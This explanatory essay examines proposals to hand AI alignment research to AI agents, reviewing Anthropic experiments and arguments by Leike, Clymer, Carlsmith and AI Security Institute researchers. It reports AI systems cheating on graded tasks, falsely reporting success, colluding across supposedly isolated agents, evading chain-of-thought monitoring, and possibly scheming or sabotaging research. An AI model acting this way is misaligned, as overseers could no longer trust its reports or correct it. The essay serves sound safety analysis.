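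The agents cheated less often than one might have expected after April. A monitoring system confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance, and none became a reported result. The monitor and the agents both ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and may have shared blind spots, so 2.4 percent is best treated as a minimum. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the model's written reasoning still tends to reveal its intentions.

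Anthropic has since reported in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that an automated system met the company's goal of matching or exceeding outside participants at finding ways around its safeguards. Radar Digital covered the result in *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026).

### Research without a score

Anthropic says the April result is "certainly not a sign" that AI models are general-purpose alignment scientists. It deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, with one objective measure of success. It says most alignment problems are "fuzzier". Chen and colleagues likewise limit their conclusions to failures that benchmarks or automated tests can measure.

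The most detailed criticism of extending such results is *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the AI Security Institute, a British government body. It distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts can verify success and agree on it, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Some fuzzy tasks, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, are still easy to judge. The paper focuses on fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong.

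One such task is deciding whether a new AI system is safe to release. Researchers can't test a powerful system by putting it where it could cause a disaster, so they have to study substitutes, such as its answers to questions about honesty or the behaviour of weaker models. They then have to judge what those results imply about the system itself. No benchmark can settle that judgment, because researchers would also have to decide how far to trust that benchmark.

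Evidence from several studies is also difficult to combine. Studies that rely on the same assumption can all be wrong at once, just as a shared hiring model can make every employer reject the same applicant. Bowkis and colleagues expect research by AI agents to be more correlated than research by people, because copies of the same model share their training.

They grant that people make serious mistakes in research too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that an invisible medium carried light, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. But alignment researchers may not get a second chance if they wrongly conclude that a dangerous system is safe.

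Bowkis and colleagues also argue that an agent's mistakes may be harder to find than a person's. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. In one of the paper's examples, an agent gives a file a name that reveals to a model that it is being tested. A lower error rate than people's may therefore not be enough to justify deploying agents.

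Suppose people write 100 studies containing 10 serious errors and reviewers catch 8, leaving 2. Suppose agents also write 100 studies, with 5 serious errors, but reviewers catch only 2, leaving 3. The agents make half as many errors but do more harm, because more of their errors go uncaught. If the agents write 1,000 studies with the same rate of errors and reviewers catch the same share, 30 errors remain.

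These are reasons for concern, but neither of Anthropic's experiments measured how many errors reviewers missed in the agents' work compared with similar human work. Chen and colleagues cite these concerns to defend their choice of problem, in which benchmarks chosen in advance, rather than a reviewer's impression, decide whether a method works. That is a fair defence of the August study, but people still had to choose the benchmarks, and the trials with only one benchmark show how misleading a bad choice can be.

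Anthropic hopes that progress on scorable problems will help with problems that can't be scored. If agents found a method of weak-to-strong supervision that worked in many fields, developers could use it to train agents to judge fuzzier research. But PGR can be calculated only with the correct labels, which the April researchers had and hid from the agents. When people supervise a system that knows more than they do, nobody will have the labels needed to check directly whether the method still works. Bowkis and colleagues raise the same objection to any plan to train agents on easy tasks and trust them on hard ones.

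Wen and colleagues expect designing good measures of success to replace thinking of ideas and testing them as the main constraint on alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues warn that agents may eventually design those measures too, and that a flaw in a measure would then affect all the research that relied on it.

There is hardly any human baseline for alignment research yet, so it is too early to say whether agents do it better or worse than people. This matters for any decision about whether AI should take over the work. Bowkis and colleagues suggest taking the notes, code and meeting records of a finished research project that is too recent for the agents to have learned about, and comparing how well agents and people continue it from the middle. They also suggest using problems that experts can judge but other people can't, and measuring how well non-experts can check an agent's work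 when the correct answer is known.

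## The proposal to hand safety research to AI

In Anthropic's experiments with AI agents as alignment researchers, people still chose the problems and judged the results. Some researchers want AI to take over those jobs too, and eventually to judge whether the next AI system is safe.

Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed the idea in *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022). People may never work out by themselves how to align a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person. Leike suggested the smaller goal of building an AI system good enough at alignment research, and well enough aligned itself, to help solve the rest of the problem. It wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try more ideas at once. People would check its proposals, and Leike found judging an alignment idea much easier than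 thinking of one. He added that if people can't recognise a good proposal even with AI's help, they won't recognise one from a person either.

OpenAI adopted the idea in July 2023, when it said in *Introducing Superalignment* that it wanted to build a "roughly human-level" automated alignment researcher. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) explains that a new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever would then use that researcher to solve the remaining problems, all within four years. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024. *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that the company also disbanded its mission alignment team in February 2026.

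OpenAI still hopes to automate the research. Fortune (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company said it was making strong progress towards building, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that would set its own research questions and need less supervision. OpenAI plans to use it to develop better safeguards, according to SiliconANGLE. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, also said that one of the company's main safeguards, checking a model's written reasoning for misbehaviour, is becoming less reliable because models are getting better at manipulating that reasoning and at working without it. The company therefore hopes that AI will help replace a check that people now use to decide whether to trust AI. For now, people at OpenAI still set research priorities, evaluate results and decide whether to deploy a system, according to Business Report's *OpenAI’s AI agents are now outworking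 humans*.

Leike, who has since moved to Anthropic, restated the goal in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He wants a model that is as good as he and his colleagues are at alignment research, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well.

### When people could step aside

Joshua Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025) sets out conditions for replacing human safety researchers altogether. By Clymer's definition, a developer has passed responsibility to AI once AI agents do most of its AI research and human oversight no longer makes much difference to safety.

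A company could reach that point without deciding to. Clymer imagines agents completing 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day, which is as much work as 5,000 people do in an eight-hour day. A researcher who still has to click "approve" can't follow that much work. The testers in Anthropic's approval study let through 86 percent of dangerous commands even when they had only one short request to read at a time.

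Clymer's argument has four steps:

1. The AI researchers are at least as capable as the people they replace, in every respect that matters for the job.
2. They are also at least as trustworthy.
3. Replacing the people therefore adds no risk.
4. Part of the job is to build and check the next generation of AI. The new researchers will do this at least as well as people would have, so their successors can be trusted too, and so on.

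The proposal applies the better-than-human argument to the people who are supposed to make AI safe. Clymer claims only that handing the work to AI could be safer than keeping people in charge, not that it would be safe. Human overseers can leak secrets, tamper with training data or make mistakes, and he thinks many of them work partly for their colleagues' approval.

He expects the first condition to be fairly easy to check. A developer can question the agents, watch them work for several months, and remove a year or two of published research from their training data to see whether the agents rediscover it. He expects the second to be harder to check, and thinks developers should probably check AI systems much more strictly than they check people.

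### Which humans the AI would have to match

Clymer simplifies the comparison by assuming that agents replace people one for one and everything else stays the same, so the baseline is an individual researcher. But safety in a laboratory also depends on how its staff check one another, who can overrule them, and what happens to someone who objects.

Suppose a company is about to release a dangerous system, and each of its 20 safety researchers has a 10 percent chance of noticing and raising the alarm. If they act independently, the chance that nobody does is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. The company then replaces them with 20 copies of a model that has a 50 percent chance of raising the alarm. Each copy is five times as likely as a person to raise it, but if they all reason alike, the chance that none does is 50 percent. Human colleagues influence one another too, so the figure for people would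 be higher than 12 percent. Clymer recognises the problem and requires that the agents' failures be no more correlated with one another than they would be with the failures of human overseers, a condition that copies of one model would have trouble meeting.

The baseline could instead be the whole laboratory, including its deadlines and investors. That is closer to the status quo and probably easier to beat. But the same managers would choose the agents' goals, decide how much computing power to devote to safety and set the release date. Replacing researchers with agents doesn't reduce the time pressure on the company, and it may remove some resistance to that pressure, because human researchers can resign or talk to a regulator.

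A best-practice baseline would be an institution where outside reviewers see the evidence and a regulator can delay a release. No AI company works entirely this way now, but governments could require it. An AI system that improves on today's laboratories might still be worse than such an institution.

Comparisons of values have the same ambiguity. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an Anthropic researcher considers what the older model Claude 3 Opus and a median human would each want after thinking everything through, and finds it hard to choose between them. This is high praise for the model, but a median human would be a poor choice to decide whether a superintelligence is safe to release.

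### Why trust is harder to compare than error rates

Waymo could estimate its cars' crash rate by letting them drive and counting the crashes. A developer can't measure an AI system's trustworthiness this way, because the system may behave well only when it is being tested.

If an agent completes 1,000 tests without doing anything dangerous, we can be 95 percent confident that it acts dangerously less than 0.3 percent of the time, but only in situations like the tests. An agent that recognises tests and behaves differently elsewhere would also pass all 1,000, so more tests of the same kind can't establish that an agent will behave the same way in use. Clymer therefore defines a trustworthy system as one whose behaviour in tests represents its behaviour in use, in every respect that matters for safety.

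People also behave better when watched, but an employer usually knows more about a person than their test results. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that a researcher often has good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to do good research. She can then accept some of his work without checking all of it. She has less evidence of this kind about an AI system, so she has to check its work more thoroughly.

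A low error rate also does little to make a system safe if its errors are deliberate. Suppose a safety team makes 1,000 decisions a year, and one of them would lead to disaster if it were wrong. A person who gets 1 percent of decisions wrong by accident has a 1 percent chance of getting that one wrong. A system that deliberately gets one decision in 1,000 wrong can choose that one. Its error rate is a tenth of the person's, but if it chooses that decision and nobody catches the error, disaster is certain.

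Researchers call an AI system a schemer if it covertly and strategically pursues aims of its own. In April 2025, Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that models were doing this. Much of the misconduct that researchers have measured is cruder. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29 percent of the time. They don't count isolated cheating as scheming, but these results are still a reason to doubt that an AI doing safety research would report that a problem has no solution yet.

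A developer also can't assume that many AI agents will fail separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry by the evaluator METR, reports that OpenAI agents meant to be isolated found ways to communicate and cooperated on a large scale to cheat in a test. The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, even though they called those agents "often-unreliable". This suggests that people may come to depend on AI for oversight before they have good reason to trust it.

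### The chain of handovers

The fourth step of Clymer's argument has to hold many times, because people hand the work to one AI system, which builds and checks a better one, which does the same in turn. If each handover has a 98 percent chance of preserving good aims, the chance that ten in a row do so is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 percent. For a 95 percent chance that all ten succeed, each handover would need about a 99.5 percent chance of success.

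The answer changes a great deal if the handovers aren't equally reliable, or if later systems can repair earlier mistakes:

| Assumption about each handover | Chance of good aims after ten |
|---|---|
| 98% success every time | 82% |
| 99.5% success every time | 95% |
| 99% at first, falling by one point each time | 57% |
| 98% success, and half of all failures repaired at the next handover | 96% |

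Clymer hopes for something like the last row. He compares alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the centre after a small push. A population of slightly different agents might notice when some of them drift, and correct them. He admits he doesn't know whether this would work.

It seems plausible for small, accidental changes. It is much less plausible for a system that hides its aims, which would have no reason to restore the original aims in its successor and might teach the successor to hide its aims too. Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to fear the case in the third row instead. As agents become more capable, their work becomes more complicated and they can go wrong in more ways, so each generation may be harder to check than the one before.

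Clymer could answer that human researchers would face the same ten steps. If they also had a 98 percent chance of succeeding at each step, they too would have an 82 percent chance of getting through all ten, and handing the research to AI would add no risk. This is correct, but an AI that is no riskier than human researchers could still be too risky. Most people would find an 18 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence unacceptable, whether humans or AI did the research.

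The comparison also ignores how often the risk is taken. Suppose that people would build two new generations in the next three years, while AI researchers would build ten. If each handover has a 98 percent chance of success whoever carries it out, the chance of a failure within three years is about 4 percent with people and 18 percent with AI. People would eventually reach the tenth generation too, but they would have more time to notice problems and decide whether to go that far.

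The first handover is the most disputed, because people have to judge it themselves. In the discussion under Clymer's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of such plans, asks how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI system that can. He imagines a foundation in 2020 that wrongly believes advanced AI is decades away. It holds essay contests to find its mistakes, but its judges always give the prize to an essay that reassures them. An AI system trained on their verdicts would learn to write reassuring essays.

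Clymer agrees that training a system to repeat its developers' opinions would fail. He wants to train it to imitate how people improve their opinions, and to check whether it responds to new evidence as the most reasonable people do. If it does, and isn't pretending, he expects it to reach conclusions about as good as people would reach with much more time.

That makes detecting pretence the main task for human researchers, as Clymer says. Another participant asks what a developer should do after catching a system pretending, since training it to stop may only teach it to hide its reasoning better. Clymer suggests using one detection method in training and a separate one to check the result. The critic replies that developers mostly won't know whether they have removed the pretence or only the signs of it, and that they will need constant suspicion to avoid fooling themselves. Clymer accepts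 this, but expects experiments to lead to methods that work. Neither has evidence that settles the question, and the whole chain depends on the answer.

Good aims aren't enough. Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar chain and assume that none of the agents is scheming, but an agent can still misjudge its successor and recommend it in good faith. They add that if the successor will also do safety research, its examiners have to establish both that it isn't scheming and that somebody will be able to judge its research well enough to assess the system after it.

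### What could go wrong, and why Carlsmith would try anyway

Carlsmith's essay is about a less drastic step than Clymer's. He wants AI systems that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. People could still inspect the work while the systems continue, and step in only when they find a problem. He treats a "hand-off", where people no longer contribute to the safety or quality of the research, as a separate question.

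Carlsmith sees three ways the proposal could fail even if the AI systems are capable enough. The first is that people can't evaluate the research. He is fairly optimistic about research that can be tested by experiment, because scientists have a good record of judging such work in physics and biology, and companies have strong commercial reasons to learn how to check AI research in other sciences. He is more worried about conceptual research, such as overall safety strategies, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing. Alignment researchers already disagree about which of their colleagues' work is good, so whether an AI is "as good as a top expert" depends on who is judging.

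The systems might also scheme, in which case they could sabotage the research or deliberately do it badly. Carlsmith thinks the first systems capable of the work may not be schemers, particularly if they arrive soon and resemble current models. If they do scheme, he hopes developers can detect or prevent it.

The last, more mundane possibility is a lack of resources. There are few examples of excellent alignment research to train on and few experts to give feedback, and a company may not devote enough staff, computing power or time to the work. Carlsmith considers this extremely serious and says he has no clever answer to it.

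Carlsmith's plan is to automate experimental research first, then use it to improve the methods for checking everything else. Thousands of automated experiments could test ways of detecting scheming, for example, or of helping people judge arguments they find difficult. Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues mainly about how far this would go. He accepts that somebody has to combine the experimental results into a judgment of whether a system is safe, and that this work is partly conceptual, but he suspects people can do most of it for the first automated researchers. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that people would make that judgment correctly.

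Carlsmith still thinks developers should try "extremely hard" to make the proposal work, because aligning a system that does alignment research as well as an expert should be no harder than aligning a superintelligence. He would not rely on the alternatives. The problem might turn out to be easy, or AI might advance slowly, but nobody controls that. Governments might agree on a long pause, or researchers might learn to copy human brains into computers and let the copies do the research.

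This is a good argument for using AI in alignment research, but a much weaker one for removing the people, because most of the benefit he describes would remain if people still checked the results. A reply to Leike's original post similarly supports getting alignment research out of early AI systems, but argues that delegation could fail in so many ways that people should also do the research themselves.

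### Slow humans and careless rivals

Supporters of handing safety research to AI reply that waiting is dangerous too. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith says the work may have to be done fast, while human researchers are slow and few. If AI speeds up the research that makes AI more capable, but people still do all the safety research, safety will fall further behind each year.

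This changes the human baseline from careful people who take as long as they need to the same people trying to keep up with machines. Almost any competent AI researcher would look good by comparison. The companies are partly responsible for this weak baseline, since they choose how fast to automate the rest of their research. Carlsmith therefore wants them to hold back even if they succeed in automating alignment research. He thinks trying to do it all frantically while AI rapidly improves itself would be extremely dangerous.

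AI may also not speed up capabilities and alignment research equally. A comment on Carlsmith's essay argues that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate, because a company can measure its success by revenue and try again if an experiment fails. Alignment research has neither advantage. If so, a general effort to automate research could widen the gap between capabilities and alignment, which it was supposed to close.

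The other reply is that a careful developer should compare handing safety research to AI with what a less careful rival would do. If the careful developer keeps its human researchers and falls behind, the rival will hand over the research first and do it worse. A company that believes this might reasonably accept risks that it would reject if it had no rivals.

Whether the careful company should hand safety research to its AI depends on whether its handover would replace the rival's. Suppose the careful company's chain has an 82 percent chance of success and the rival's has 60 percent. If the careful company can prevent the rival's attempt by going first, it reduces the chance of failure from 40 to 18 percent. But if both go ahead independently, and either failure would be a disaster, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.82 × 0.60, or about 51 percent, so the careful company would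 have made things worse by taking part. It might still help if its AI researchers found safety methods that the rival would use, or if its system could limit the damage from the rival's. Every company in the race can also describe the others as careless, so outsiders have reason to ask for evidence before they accept this defence.

### No single moment of "human-level" ability

AI has developed unevenly across skills, but Leike's proposal and OpenAI's 2023 plan both refer to a human level of ability as if an AI system would reach it in every relevant skill at about the same time. Go programs that could beat the best human players had flaws that much weaker players learned to exploit. Anthropic's agents outscored human researchers only on narrow problems that a machine could grade.

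Uneven ability is a problem for Leike's plan to have people check the work. He writes in *Alignment is not solved* that people will be able to read and understand what a human-level automated researcher does, because it works in their field. But by the time AI matches people at the hardest parts of the job, it will probably be far ahead of them at the rest, reading more papers and running more experiments than any person can follow. There may never be a system that is good enough to do all the work but still close enough to human ability for people to supervise.

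Companies are therefore more likely to hand over one task at a time. A company might let agents write the code, then choose the experiments, then summarise the evidence for the people who decide on a release. The agents could pass a fair comparison with the person who did each task before, even if no comparison tested whether they could notice that something was wrong with the research as a whole. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that a handover to nearly human-level systems might seem fine at first, and that early successes could make people complacent.

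To test whether a company's human oversight still works, Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team instruct an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with AI assistance, tries to find them. If the reviewers miss most of the serious errors, the company has already delegated more to AI than it intended.
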